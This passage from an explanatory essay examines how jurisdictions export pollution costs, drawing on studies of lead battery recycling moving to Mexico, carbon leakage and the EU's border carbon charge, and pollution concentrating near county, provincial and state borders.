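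The effect differed sharply by type of hospital. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which serve mostly poor families outside the social security system, the share of underweight babies rose by 4.8 percentage points from 12.8%, or about 48 more per thousand births. Tanaka and colleagues found no significant effect in private hospitals or other public ones.

The harm seems to have lasted past birth. *Toxic Recycling*, a preliminary draft by Litzow, Cecato and colleagues (2023), compares test scores at schools near the same plants with scores at schools farther away. After 2009, maths scores within two miles fell by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations relative to the others, and by slightly more at schools downwind, as one would expect if lead in the air was the cause. Poorer communities again did worse. Litzow and colleagues estimate the lost lifetime earnings at $16 million to $39 million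 a year, which they think probably exceeds the cost of controlling the lead.

This closely fits the earlier definition of cost export. The American limit applied only to lead in American air. A recycler could meet it by trapping the lead or by letting the batteries go to Mexico, where lead drifting over a school didn't affect anyone's compliance. The harm didn't require anyone to want underweight babies in Mexico, or to be unaware of the danger. Phillip Toyne, a lawyer, warned Ford executives in 2005 that the lead in car batteries was poisoning people, according to The Examination's *The auto industry was warned* (2025).

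Much of the improvement in American air probably came from real cuts in pollution, and a smaller part from moving pollution abroad. American lead output from recycled batteries fell by only 13% between 2007 and 2014, while lead in the air near the worst plants fell by 44%. Ten of the 15 American recyclers were still running in 2014.

Whether the total harm grew is harder to settle. Litzow and colleagues cite an estimate that Mexican plants emit 20 times as much lead as American ones. If that is right, each battery that crossed the border added to the world's lead pollution. But the estimate comes from two campaign groups, and hardly anyone measured lead in the air outside Mexico City. *Improved Lead Battery Recycling*, by OK International, one of the two groups, also reports extensive soil contamination around Mexican plants. The total also depends on how much American babies gained, which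 Tanaka and colleagues did not measure. Earlier studies suggest that the gain was small, but people near the American plants are poorer than average and may have benefited more than those studies imply.

Weak regulation wasn't Mexico's only attraction. Rice's *Lead Battery Recycling and the Ecologically Unequal Exchange of a Crescive Contaminant* reports that Clarios, a battery company, owns two of the largest lead smelters in Mexico, which handle more than two-thirds of the batteries in this trade. According to a company filing quoted in the paper, recycling a ton there costs 70% less than paying an outside recycler. Some of that gap must come from wages and from cutting out another firm's profit. In 2013 the head of the NAFTA countries' joint environmental commission told EcoAméricas that it was hard to link the rise in exports strongly to Mexico's rules for lead smelters. But Mexican wages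 had been low for decades, so they don't explain why exports took off within months of the new American limit. Battery exports also rose relative to exports of other metal products at that time, so a general upheaval in trade doesn't explain the increase either.

Tanaka and colleagues offer the case as a counterexample to the World Bank's 2020 statement that polluters had not moved to countries with weaker rules, but they do not claim it is typical. Used batteries and recovered lead are both easy to transport, which is unusual for an industry with such high pollution costs.

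### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard, made a rival prediction in 1991 and developed it with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They argued that strict rules make firms examine their processes and find cleaner, cheaper ways to work. In the strong form of this *Porter hypothesis*, the savings more than cover the cost of complying. In the city's case, this would mean a sorting plant that earns more from scrap metal than it costs to run. Cleaning up would then make money, and even an AI that ignored the villagers would have no reason to ship them waste.

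The weak form, in which strict rules lead to more innovation, has fairly good support. The evidence that firms end up more profitable or productive is mixed. Some older studies found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters, and often attributed this to Porter's mechanism. Levinson and Taylor argue instead that those industries had other advantages that the studies failed to measure.

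Shapiro and Walker's results fit the weak form, since American factories responded to stricter rules mainly by producing more cleanly. They don't establish the strong form. The American Economic Association noted when publicising the paper that the two economists did not examine whether the benefits of the rules exceeded their costs. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) reports that toxic releases from American facilities tend to grow faster when the parent company's sales are high and more slowly when it invests heavily, which is consistent with new equipment being cleaner. These are associations, and companies that invest heavily may differ from others in many ways.

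The battery industry responded in both ways. Johnson Controls, the car-parts maker that later sold its battery business as Clarios, had built a recycling plant in Mexico by 2004. In June 2009, five months after the new limit took effect, it announced a plant in South Carolina, the first new battery recycler in the United States in 20 years. The company was still willing to recycle at home under strict rules, but the exports continued despite the new plant.

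### Bans on exporting waste

Governments can also forbid the shipment itself. The main treaty is the Basel Convention, in force since 1992, which requires an exporter of hazardous waste to get the consent of the country receiving it. A later amendment, in force since 2019, bars the OECD and EU countries it binds from sending such waste to poorer countries outside those groups.

The United States has never ratified the convention. Members may not, in principle, trade hazardous waste with a non-member unless the two have a separate agreement. The United States has such agreements for its exports only with Canada and Mexico, so Tanaka and colleagues could treat Mexico as the only poor country that could legally receive American batteries. The treaty protected people near recycling plants in most of the developing world, but exports to Mexico remained legal, and the batteries went there. Because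 Mexico belongs to the OECD, the 2019 amendment would not have stopped these exports even if the United States had joined.

American steelmakers also send hundreds of thousands of tons of hazardous dust to a plant near Monterrey, Mexico, that extracts zinc from it. A Guardian investigation, summarised in Environmental Health News' *US hazardous waste sent to Mexico raises concerns about toxic exposure*, found lead inside nearby buildings at up to 1,760 times the level at which American authorities would act. This shows that contamination can occur where waste is exported legally, but not that American rules caused the steelmakers to send the dust there.

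A ban by one importing country can redirect waste to others. China was the main buyer of the world's plastic scrap until 2018, when it banned most imports of it. The ban worked for China, but much of the scrap then went to Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, where it could end up in a new dump next to a village. All three countries soon brought in restrictions of their own.

An export ban avoids some of this because it covers many destinations at once. The European Union is due to stop exporting plastic waste to countries outside the OECD in November 2026. Exporters will still be able to send it to OECD members, including Turkey, which was for years one of the largest buyers of European plastic waste.

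## Did countries that cut their carbon emissions move them abroad?

The lead that crossed into Mexico harmed the people who lived near the recycling plants. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, warms the planet by the same amount wherever a factory releases it. A country that moves its emissions abroad instead of cutting them therefore doesn't protect even its own residents from climate change. Most studies of European manufacturers in the years up to 2014 found that hardly any emissions had moved abroad. Later studies found that more had moved, but in most of their estimates the rise abroad cancelled only a small part of the cut at home.

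### The leakage rate

The *leakage rate* is the rise in emissions outside a policy area divided by the cut inside it that caused the rise. If a group of countries cuts 100 million tonnes, and this causes emissions elsewhere to rise by 15 million, the leakage rate is 15% and the world's emissions fall by 85 million tonnes. At 100% the policy doesn't reduce the world's emissions, and above 100% it increases them.

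The leakage rate can be low even when some of the domestic cuts raise total emissions. Suppose factories cut 94 of those 100 million tonnes by installing cleaner equipment and the other 6 million by closing production lines. Customers of the closed lines then buy the same goods from foreign plants that emit two and a half times as much, which adds 15 million tonnes abroad. The leakage rate is only 15%, although moving that production increased its emissions by 9 million tonnes.

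Emissions can leak in several ways. A carbon price raises costs for the steelmakers who pay it, so rivals abroad can undercut them and take some of their customers. Over a longer period, a steelmaker may build its next furnace in a country with no carbon price. Emissions can also leak through the fuel market, even if no production moves abroad. When a large region burns less oil, the world price falls and everyone else burns more. If the region burns 100 million fewer barrels and the rest of the world burns an extra 20 million, a fifth of the cut has leaked.

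A carbon price can also reduce emissions outside the area it covers, which is called negative leakage. This happens, for example, when foreign firms copy clean technology that the price encouraged. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, cites Japanese companies that cut emissions at their sites both inside and outside the Tokyo and Saitama trading systems.

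Leakage is an unusual cost export because some of the harm always returns to the area whose policy caused it. Even an area that depends on outsiders for nothing bears its share of the world's climate damage. If that share is a tenth, the area has a selfish reason to care about a tenth of the harm from each leaked tonne. But that reason counts only if the area's objective includes climate damage. Many climate targets cover only emissions released within a border, and a minister or an AI scored on such a target would gain as much from a cut that leaked completely as from one that did not leak at all.

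### What the models predicted

Economists had to forecast leakage before there was much to measure. They simulate a simplified world economy with a carbon price in some countries, then compare the result with a simulation without a carbon price anywhere. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) pooled 310 estimates from 25 such studies. When the models included no measures to prevent leakage, most estimates were between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%.

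Chen and colleagues found a mean leakage rate of about 27% across 25 modelling studies, with estimates running from −8% to 90%. The choice of model explains some of this spread. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than the rest, many of which covered only electricity or a single heavy industry. A model of the steel market alone, for example, leaves out most of the ways the wider economy would adjust.

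The forecasts also depend on how many countries take part. Each additional 10% of world emissions under a carbon price lowered the predicted leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. One of the reviewed studies found that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. China has a huge market and a lot of energy-intensive industry, so if it also charged for carbon, European firms would have far fewer attractive places to move.

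### What European manufacturers did

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, made it possible to check the forecasts. It caps the total emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and factories. A plant's owner must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide the plant emits. Firms can buy and sell allowances, so the market price of an allowance is the price of emitting a tonne.

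If the EU's emissions trading system had caused leakage through trade, Europe should have begun importing more carbon in the goods whose makers faced the highest costs. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, looked for this in trade between pairs of countries and in each sector's net trade. They used four measures of how strict the system was for a sector and found no evidence of leakage with any of them.

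Leakage should be easiest to find inside multinational companies. A firm that already owns a cement works in Germany and another in Egypt can shift output between them without building anything. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) examined the regional emissions of 1,122 companies, of which 261 had plants in the trading system. They found no shift of emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014, even among energy-intensive companies or towards countries with lax climate policies. The companies reported these figures themselves, in a voluntary survey that covers mainly large public firms, so a company that had moved emissions abroad could have left them out.

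*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) has better data on one country, France. It uses official records of fuel use at factories to compare firms inside the system with similar firms outside it, before and after 2005. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% relative to the others in the first phase, up to 2007, and by 16% in the second, up to 2012. If they had lost business to foreign rivals, one would expect their output and employment to have fallen, but there was no detectable fall in either. They also did not import more of their inputs, or inputs that took more carbon to make, but invested in cleaner production.

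This is good evidence that the cuts were real, and it fits the American finding that factories became cleaner mainly by changing how they worked. But some other kinds of leakage are easier to find. Chen and colleagues pooled studies of trade in goods and found an effect close to zero. Their pooled studies of investment, which covered both European and Chinese emissions trading systems, showed a clear shift towards places without a carbon price. A new foreign plant takes years to build, so investment can move well before trade figures change. In China, regulated firms also shifted emissions to sister companies outside the regional pilot schemes.

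Emissions from electricity leak more readily than those from cement, since a power company can buy electricity from a neighbouring state over existing lines. In one model in the review, leakage from California's carbon market is 45%. Daubanes and colleagues estimate 42% for electricity, and point out that US coal exports rose as American power companies moved from coal to gas. Counting the emissions from that exported coal could push total leakage above 100%, which would mean the policy had increased world emissions.

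### Why manufacturers stayed

For most of this period, moving would have saved very little. The price of an allowance rose above €30 in 2006 but halved that April, when firms turned out to have more allowances than they needed. By the end of 2007, allowances were almost worthless. After a brief recovery to €30 in 2008, the price stayed between €8 and €15 for the rest of the second phase. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide. The carbon would add €160 to the cost of the steel at €80 an allowance, but only €20 at €10. Saving €20 a tonne is unlikely to cover the cost of a new steelworks and the shipping.

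Governments also gave manufacturers most of their allowances free, which can give firms a reason to stay in Europe. If a plant receives free allowances only while it keeps running, a company that moves its production abroad gives up a valuable subsidy. Colmer and colleagues argue that a free allowance should not change a firm's decision about whether to emit one more tonne, because the firm could sell the allowance if it cut the tonne instead. According to the European Commission, free allowances still covered nearly half of the emissions from the system's power stations and factories in 2024.

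The measurements also miss the rise in emissions abroad when fuel gets cheaper, which many of the models include. If Europe's lower demand reduces the price of coal and a power station in Asia burns more of it, records of French factories will not show the increase. Comparing regulated firms with unregulated ones does not help, because fuel gets cheaper for both. The low measured rates are therefore a reason to doubt the larger forecasts of factories moving away, but they provide very little evidence about the forecasts of emissions from cheaper fuel.

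### More leakage as prices rose

Coster, Di Giovanni and Mejean, in *Carbon leakage through firms' supply chain adaptation*, followed French firms' imports up to 2019, by which time the system had tightened. They called an input "dirty" if the trading system covered the industry that made it, as with steel or cement, and "clean" if not. Low wages in China would make both kinds attractive to import, but the carbon price raises the European cost of only the dirty kind. Between 2004 and 2019, the share of dirty inputs that French firms bought from outside the system rose by 15% relative to the share of clean inputs. An unrelated boom in foreign steelmaking could produce part of this pattern, but the timing fits the policy, since the trend had been slightly downward before 2005.

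All of this shift came from firms that the system did not regulate. That probably explains why Colmer and colleagues found no outsourcing among the same country's factories. For example, a steelmaker that has to buy allowances might stay where it is and install a cleaner furnace, while its customer, an unregulated carmaker, buys some steel from Russia because European steel has become more expensive. A study that followed only the steelmaker would miss this shift.

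In 2014 France introduced a carbon tax and Germany did not. *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) found that emissions around the African subsidiaries of French multinationals then rose by about 2.4% more than emissions around those of German ones. The paper also studied more than 1,500 multinationals with nearly 16,000 African subsidiaries between 2010 and 2019. The more a company's European operations faced rising carbon prices, the more emissions rose around its African sites, particularly in countries with weak environmental policies.

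These percentages are not leakage rates, which compare the tonnes added abroad with the tonnes cut at home. If a company cuts 100,000 tonnes in Europe and its African subsidiaries emit 200,000 tonnes, a 2% rise there adds 4,000 tonnes, for a leakage rate of 4%. But where Känzig and colleagues could observe a company's worldwide emissions, they found no significant change. The leakage rate could be close to 100%, or the sample could be too small to reveal a modest fall. They had to estimate the African emissions from maps of the area around each site, so a neighbour's new factory could also affect the figures.

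Two OECD working papers estimate leakage rates. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* covers cement and steel plants in 140 countries. Each extra dollar on the price of a tonne of carbon cut the plants' emissions by 1.3% on average, and a rough calculation suggests that leakage through trade offset about 13% of those cuts. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3%, but the average was 14% because a few sectors leaked far more than the rest. The highest rates were in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. Carbon taxes and trading systems raised both the volume of imports and the carbon that went into them, while support for clean technology tended to make imports cleaner.

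The OECD averages are close to the 14% average in Branger and Quirion's collection of forecasts. The match is partly coincidental, because the forecasts include leakage caused by cheaper fuel, while the OECD figures cover only leakage through trade. Still, the old forecasts no longer look too high. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, note that researchers had traditionally found little leakage, but at historically low carbon prices. In 2019 a European allowance cost only about €24.50. European prices have since risen much higher, and hardly any of the evidence above comes from the years of higher prices.

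### Territorial accounts and carbon footprints

Making the goods that rich countries import emits a lot of carbon abroad, but this does not by itself prove that those countries moved their own emissions there, as critics often claim. A *territorial* account counts what a country emits within its borders. A *consumption-based* account adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports.

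If a country emits 100 million tonnes at home, including 20 million from making exports, and imports goods whose production emitted 35 million abroad, its consumption-based emissions are 115 million tonnes. Suppose that ten years later it emits 80 million at home, still including 20 million for exports, and its imports account for 60 million. Its territorial emissions have fallen by 20%, but its consumption-based emissions have risen to 120 million.

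The growth in imports reflects leakage if a carbon price drove the factories out. If the factories left for lower wages and would have gone anyway, the leakage rate is zero, but the accounts look the same in both cases. The accounts can also miss real leakage. If climate policy in our country makes oil cheaper and people in India drive more as a result, the extra emissions appear in neither of our country's totals.

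The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries, counted only the emissions produced within each country's borders and gave developing countries no targets. In *Growth in emission transfers via international trade from 1990 to 2008*, Peters, Minx and colleagues (2011) estimated the emissions from producing imports, which this accounting left out. Over those years, emissions within the countries with targets roughly held steady. But the emissions from producing their imports from developing countries, minus those from producing their exports to developing countries, grew from 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than the reductions under the protocol.

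Most of that growth probably came from offshoring for reasons other than climate policy. Carbon prices fall hardest on energy-intensive goods such as steel and cement, yet Peters and colleagues found that other manufacturing played a key role in the transfers. Europe's trading system also began only in 2005, when most of the period was over. But a factory that moved abroad for cheaper labour still helped a government meet its territorial target, just as replacing a coal plant with a wind farm did.

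Carbon transfers between countries have not kept growing by every measure. *Embodied carbon emissions in the supply chains of multinational enterprises* (2020) proposes a third kind of account, which assigns a factory's emissions to the country that invested in it. By that measure, transfers had been declining in the years before the paper was published.

### How Europe charges for carbon at the border

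The EU now charges for the carbon emitted in making some imports, through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). The charge is meant to ensure that foreign steel, for example, faces the same carbon price as European steel, so that buyers can't avoid the price by importing. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

An importer first needs authorisation, unless it imports 50 tonnes or less a year of the covered metals, cement and fertilisers combined. According to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM*, the official reasoning is that this limit exempts about 90% of importers while keeping at least 99% of the emissions within the scheme. An importer that exceeds the limit owes the charge on the whole year's imports.

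The importer then has to establish how much carbon was emitted in making the goods. It can use the foreign plant's actual emissions, which an independent verifier has to check. According to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), the verifier must generally visit the plant in the first year and at least once every two years after that. The importer can instead use the default value that the EU publishes for each product and country, which is the country's average plus a mark-up. Where a country has no reliable data, the EU uses the average of the ten highest-emitting exporters.

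The importer must hand in one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, at a price that follows the price of European allowances. Suppose it imports 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production emitted 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and certificates cost €80 each. The bill is €160,000. If the foreign steelmaker has already paid its own government €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or €40,000, the importer can deduct that and owes €120,000. For now the actual bill would be lower, because European steelmakers still receive some free allowances and the EU reduces the charge on imports to match. According to the European Parliament's *Carbon leakage*, the EU will phase in the charge between 2026 and 2034 as the free allowances end.

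Importers have owed the charge since 1 January 2026, after two years in which they only had to report. In the first six days they declared about 1.66 million tonnes of goods, 98% of it iron and steel, according to SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly* (2026). Nobody has paid yet, because certificates only go on sale on 1 February 2027. Importers must hand in the first ones, for goods they brought in during 2026, by 30 September 2027 (Delsuax, *The CBAM Definitive Phase*, 2026). By November 2026 the Commission had set the rules for deducting foreign carbon prices and had listed systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* reports that Iceland and Norway will apply the charge from January 2027.

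No one has paid the border charge yet, so estimates of its effect still come from models. In the studies Branger and Quirion collected, charges of this kind reduced the mean leakage rate from 14% to 6%. Coster and colleagues simulated French firms' purchases at a carbon price of €100. The trading system alone cut world emissions by 1.8 million tonnes. Adding a border charge made the cut about four times as large, because French firms stopped switching to Russian and Chinese suppliers. It also increased the rise in French manufacturing prices tenfold, from 0.05% to about 0.5%. In *Carbon Border Adjustments*, Dechezleprêtre, Haramboure and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation for the OECD that follows the charge along supply chains. Bloomberg Tax's *Carbon Border Tax Reduces Global Emissions, Leakage, Says OECD* (2025) reports their conclusion that the charge reduces leakage and could eliminate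 it if the EU also made other policy changes.

The charge will probably not stop all leakage. It does not help a European steelmaker competing in Brazil, where its rivals pay no carbon price, and the think tank Bruegel expects this gap to sustain pressure for free allowances. The charge also covers steel but not most products made from it, so a firm could avoid it by importing finished washing machines. The Commission has proposed extending the charge to some of these products. A charge on imports also cannot stop other countries from burning the fuel that Europe no longer uses.

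### Sending Europe the clean steel

Exporters may be able to lower what they owe under Europe's carbon border charge without cutting emissions. A country might have two steel mills, each producing a million tonnes a year. One emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other emits 2. Europe buys a million tonnes of steel, half from each mill, and making it emits 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Once the charge applies, the cleaner mill sends all its steel to Europe and the dirtier mill supplies everyone else. The emissions from making Europe's imports fall by a third, to 1 million tonnes. Both mills run as before, so the country still emits 3 million tonnes.

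The choice between actual emissions and default values makes this worse. The average for the two mills is 1.5 tonnes, and a mark-up of, say, 10% would bring the default to 1.65. An importer of clean steel would report the actual figure of 1, while an importer of dirty steel would use the default and pay for 1.65 tonnes instead of 2. The EU could prevent both tricks by charging every mill the national average, since sending Europe the clean steel would no longer lower anyone's bill. But then the dirty mill would gain almost nothing by cutting its emissions.

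Defenders of the charge can reply that reshuffling only works while there is enough clean steel to meet European demand. If Europe wanted 1.5 million tonnes from this country, a third of it would have to come from the dirty mill, giving its owner a reason to invest in a better furnace. Reshuffling also stops being profitable if the exporting country charges for carbon itself, because the dirty mill then pays wherever its steel goes. The EU has built this into its rules. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that importers can deduct a foreign carbon price only if it applies to goods sold in the exporting country as well as to exports.

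It is unclear how much reshuffling will happen. EsadeGeo's *Climate Dumping and the Limits of CBAM* (2025) found that the trial years had exposed technical loopholes and legal ambiguity, and the Commission has proposed further rules against avoidance. The risk seems greatest where Europe buys a small share of a country's output, since a few clean plants could then supply everything Europe buys.

### The bill for poor exporters

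Border charges can also burden people who did little to cause climate change. Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012) compared results from several modelling teams for the Energy Modeling Forum and found that the main economic effect of the charges was to shift the cost of cutting emissions onto countries outside the scheme. Känzig and colleagues point out that the operations that move to Africa bring jobs and growth as well as emissions, so preventing leakage deprives some very poor countries of those benefits.

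The default values add to the problem. A fairly clean mill in a country with poor records could face a charge based on the ten highest-emitting exporters, unless its owner pays for independent verification. Verification is a modest expense for a large Korean steelmaker but a serious one for a small mill in a poor country.

One reply is that the exporting country can keep the money by charging its own carbon price. In the earlier example, the importer owed €160,000 on steel whose maker had paid no carbon price at home. If the steelmaker's government charged €80 a tonne, it would collect the €160,000 and Europe would get nothing. Turkey adopted rules for its own emissions trading system in August 2026, and Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026) presents them as part of the country's response to Europe's rules.

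This works less well for a poor country. Under the same rule that discourages reshuffling, it could earn the deduction only by imposing the carbon price on steel and cement that its own people buy, not just on exports to Europe. A government trying to build cheap housing might reasonably refuse. Europe could exempt the poorest countries, but that would give polluting firms an obvious place to move, and Känzig and colleagues found that emissions already rise most where environmental rules are weakest. Alternatively, Europe could keep the charge and return the revenue to the countries that paid it, much as the city could have compensated the villagers and still been better off.

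## Does pollution gather just beyond a jurisdiction's border?

When a lead smelter's work moves from the United States to Mexico, it is hard to tell whether weaker rules or lower wages drew it there, because Mexico has both. Neighbouring counties in one Brazilian state share the same national and state laws, so if a river gets dirtier as it nears the border between two of them, weaker law on the far side can't be the cause. A more likely cause is that the upstream mayor answers only to upstream voters.

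Borders rarely move, and they often follow features that affect pollution anyway, such as hills or thinly settled land. Brazil is useful because its county borders did move. According to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026), generous federal subsidies and lenient rules encouraged districts to break away, and the number of local governments rose from 4,124 in 1988 to 5,507 in 1996, when Congress effectively stopped the splitting. In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (2017), Lipscomb and Mobarak compared pollution at the same point on a river before and after the borders changed.

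### A mayor's view of the river

Brazilian counties have a good deal of say over what enters a river. They decide where people may settle and help extend sewers, and they can fine polluters. In Lipscomb and Mobarak's model, the mayor chooses how much pollution to allow at each point x along the river. She weighs what people there gain from it against the harm to people downstream, but only as far as the county's exit border, b. At her best choice,

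u′(q) − c = (1/f(x)) ∫ₓᵇ e^(−α(t−x)) f(t) dt

The left side is what a person at x gains from consuming slightly more, after paying for it. Each unit consumed puts a unit of pollution in the water. On the right, f is the number of people living at each point and α is how fast the river cleans itself. The integral adds up the harm to people downstream as far as b, leaving out those beyond b who drink the same water.

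Suppose one person lives on each kilometre of a long river, and pollution fades by about a tenth per kilometre. A unit of sewage then does 10 units of harm in total, wherever it enters. If it enters 8 kilometres before the border, about 5.5 of those units fall on the mayor's own residents. If it enters 1 kilometre before the border, less than 1 unit does. If the county then splits, and the outlet that was 8 kilometres from the border is now only 2 kilometres from it, the harm the mayor counts from that outlet drops from 5.5 units to 1.8, although the total harm is still 10 units.

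The model therefore predicts that pollution rises at an increasing rate as a river approaches the exit border. The increase should stop or reverse just past the border, because the next mayor has a whole county of her own residents downstream. A stretch of river that crosses more borders should also be more polluted.

### What happened when the borders moved

Lipscomb and Mobarak tested this with 5,989 pairs of readings from 372 pairs of neighbouring monitoring stations between 1990 and 2007. Border changes affected 191 of the station pairs. They measured biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that microbes use to break down organic waste, which is a common sign of sewage. They compared each station with itself over time and controlled for seasons, yearly changes in each river basin, and local population and income.

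Pollution rose by 2.1% for every kilometre that the exit border moved closer to a station. The rate was 2.0% per kilometre at 1 kilometre from the border and 1.4% at 10 kilometres. Each extra border between two stations added 3.2% to the pollution picked up between them. For a typical station, a split added one border and moved the exit border from 6 kilometres away to 3. Lipscomb and Mobarak estimate that these two changes together raised pollution by about 9%. Pollution at the average station was already 3.5 milligrams per litre, and water stops being acceptable for recreation at 4.

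Lipscomb and Mobarak found no significant rise in pollution towards the future borders in data from before the splits. This suggests that the later pattern didn't arise just because counties split in fast-growing places, where rivers would have become dirtier anyway. When they compared only places that had split, where some borders had moved a long way and others hardly at all, the effect of each extra border grew to around 5%, but the effect of distance was no longer statistically significant. Soil erosion, which mayors can't easily control, showed no consistent border pattern. The new counties also had larger combined budgets than the old ones, which should have helped to keep the water clean.

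The evidence that extra borders make rivers dirtier is fairly strong. How pollution changes with distance from a border is less certain, because estimates within a few kilometres of one are very imprecise. It is even less certain how mayors caused the extra pollution. Local water managers blamed shanty towns that counties tolerated near the exit border, and satellite images show night-time lights growing faster there, but only by an extra 0.04% of average brightness.

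### Rivers that leave the country

The Brazilian results build on work by the economist Hilary Sigman. Her *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001) used United Nations monitoring data to compare international rivers with rivers that stay inside one country. It found that countries may substantially increase pollution by ignoring their neighbours. But the estimates changed once she accounted for lasting differences between countries. A poor country with many shared rivers and few sewage works would produce the same pattern even if who lived downstream had no effect on how much it polluted.

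In her later work on the United States, Sigman makes a tighter comparison. The federal government gradually let states run their own water pollution permitting, so she could compare the same stations before and after the state upstream took over. Lipscomb and Mobarak report that water quality fell by 4% downstream of the states that had taken control, at a cost of about $17 million a year.

Countries seem to treat water itself much the same way. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, found that major dams are more common in parts of a river basin some distance upstream of a foreign country. They also found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing reduce this. Sigman found only limited support for the idea that trade helps too, by giving a country that sells a lot to its downstream neighbour something to lose from a quarrel.

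### The last county before the provincial border

In 2001 China's central government ordered provinces to cut pollutant discharges by 10% over five years and began to judge provincial officials partly on the result. *Polluting thy neighbor* (Cai, Chen and Gong, 2016) examined how provinces responded along 24 major rivers.

They started with pairs of neighbouring riverside counties, one just upstream of a provincial border and the other just downstream. They compared output in seven water-polluting industries, such as paper and chemicals, with output in other industries, in case one county was more industrial overall. Upstream provinces might also suit polluting industries better for reasons unrelated to the river, such as raw materials. To remove that effect, they subtracted the same difference for two neighbouring counties on the same border but away from the river.

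The last riverside county in a province had 20.2% more output per water-polluting industry than the county across the border, and it attracted more new firms in those industries. The effect disappeared when Cai and colleagues ran the same test on counties in the middle of provinces.

Provinces seem to have done this by charging lower pollution fees. In 2004, water-polluting firms in the last county paid 11.5% less in fees than similar firms in the interior, after allowing for size and output. Private firms, which are the most sensitive to costs, accounted for most of the extra production, while state-owned firms showed no clear response. The border effect had been much weaker before 2001, so the order to clean up seems to have made the dumping worse.

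It could do so because the central government used a formula to estimate each firm's discharges from its production instead of measuring them, and local officials handled the estimates. A province that had to accept some dirty factories had good reason to be strict where its own people drank the water and lenient where the river was about to leave the province. Nationally, one of the main water pollutants had fallen by only 2% by 2005, instead of the planned 10%. Cai and colleagues had no water readings for these years, so their 20.2% refers to factory output, and the effect on the river might be larger or smaller.

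Making pollution public can have a similar effect. In *Undisclosed Pollution*, Woodhouse studied 180 counties along 20 Chinese rivers and found that after rules required the disclosure of environmental information, downstream counties had more water-polluting firms and higher emissions, while other counties had fewer such firms. Residents can complain about the pollution they read about, but officials face less pressure from people in the neighboring province.

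If borders cause the problem, removing one should help. China carried out more than 3,000 township mergers between 2002 and 2008. Some factories that had been at the edge of a township were now in the middle of one, so their smoke fell on its own residents. EPIC's *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers* reports that these factories then received lower subsidies and paid higher effective tax rates. Land prices near the old borders also rose, which is consistent with buyers expecting the area to become cleaner.

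Pollution doesn't always gather at borders, though. Along the Yangtze, rules tightened most in the downstream cities, and polluting industry moved towards the upper river, where its waste passes more people on the way to the sea. One American study, which Cai and colleagues cite as an exception, found that inspectors visited polluting plants more often in counties on state borders than in the interior. An official who fears a lawsuit from a neighbouring jurisdiction, or whose rules are stricter than the neighbours', has different incentives from the mayor in the model.

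### Sending smoke over the line

Wind changes direction more than a river does, but most places have a prevailing wind. Morehouse and Rubin, two economists, tested whether American coal power plants were sited to take advantage of it. For each plant, they compared how much of its home county and state lay upwind and how much lay downwind. If planners had ignored the wind, neither area should be consistently smaller. Coal plants tended to have less of their own county and state downwind than upwind. Gas plants, which pollute far less, showed no such pattern, although they also need land, cooling water and power lines. Within six hours of release, about half of the coal plants' particle pollution had left the state where it was released.

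The number of local governments also seems to matter. In *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, Hatfield and Kosec compared American metropolitan areas that contain many local governments with those that contain few. Since a polluted area might have more governments for some unrelated reason, they used only the differences in the number of governments that natural features of the landscape could explain. Areas with more governments had significantly worse air, which they estimate lowered house prices by at least 3%. This fits the Brazilian finding about extra borders, though it doesn't show where the pollution from each jurisdiction went.

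An existing plant can still send its smoke further by building a taller chimney. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national limits on certain pollutants in the air near the ground. A power station with a short chimney and dirty coal might break the limit in the next town. It could burn cleaner coal or install equipment to remove the sulphur, but a tall chimney was often cheaper. Faster winds high above the town then carried the smoke away, and it came down thinly over a much larger area, often in another state. Nearby monitors recorded cleaner air even if the station emitted as much sulphur as before.

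The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. In 1977 Congress tried to remove the incentive to build them by barring plants from counting height beyond good engineering practice towards meeting their pollution limits. Some height is useful because it keeps smoke out of the eddies around buildings. Many of the tall chimneys stayed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 284 chimneys of at least 500 feet at 172 coal power plants at the end of 2010. About a third were in five states along the Ohio River Valley, upwind of much of the east coast. More than half of the boilers connected to these 284 chimneys had no scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide.

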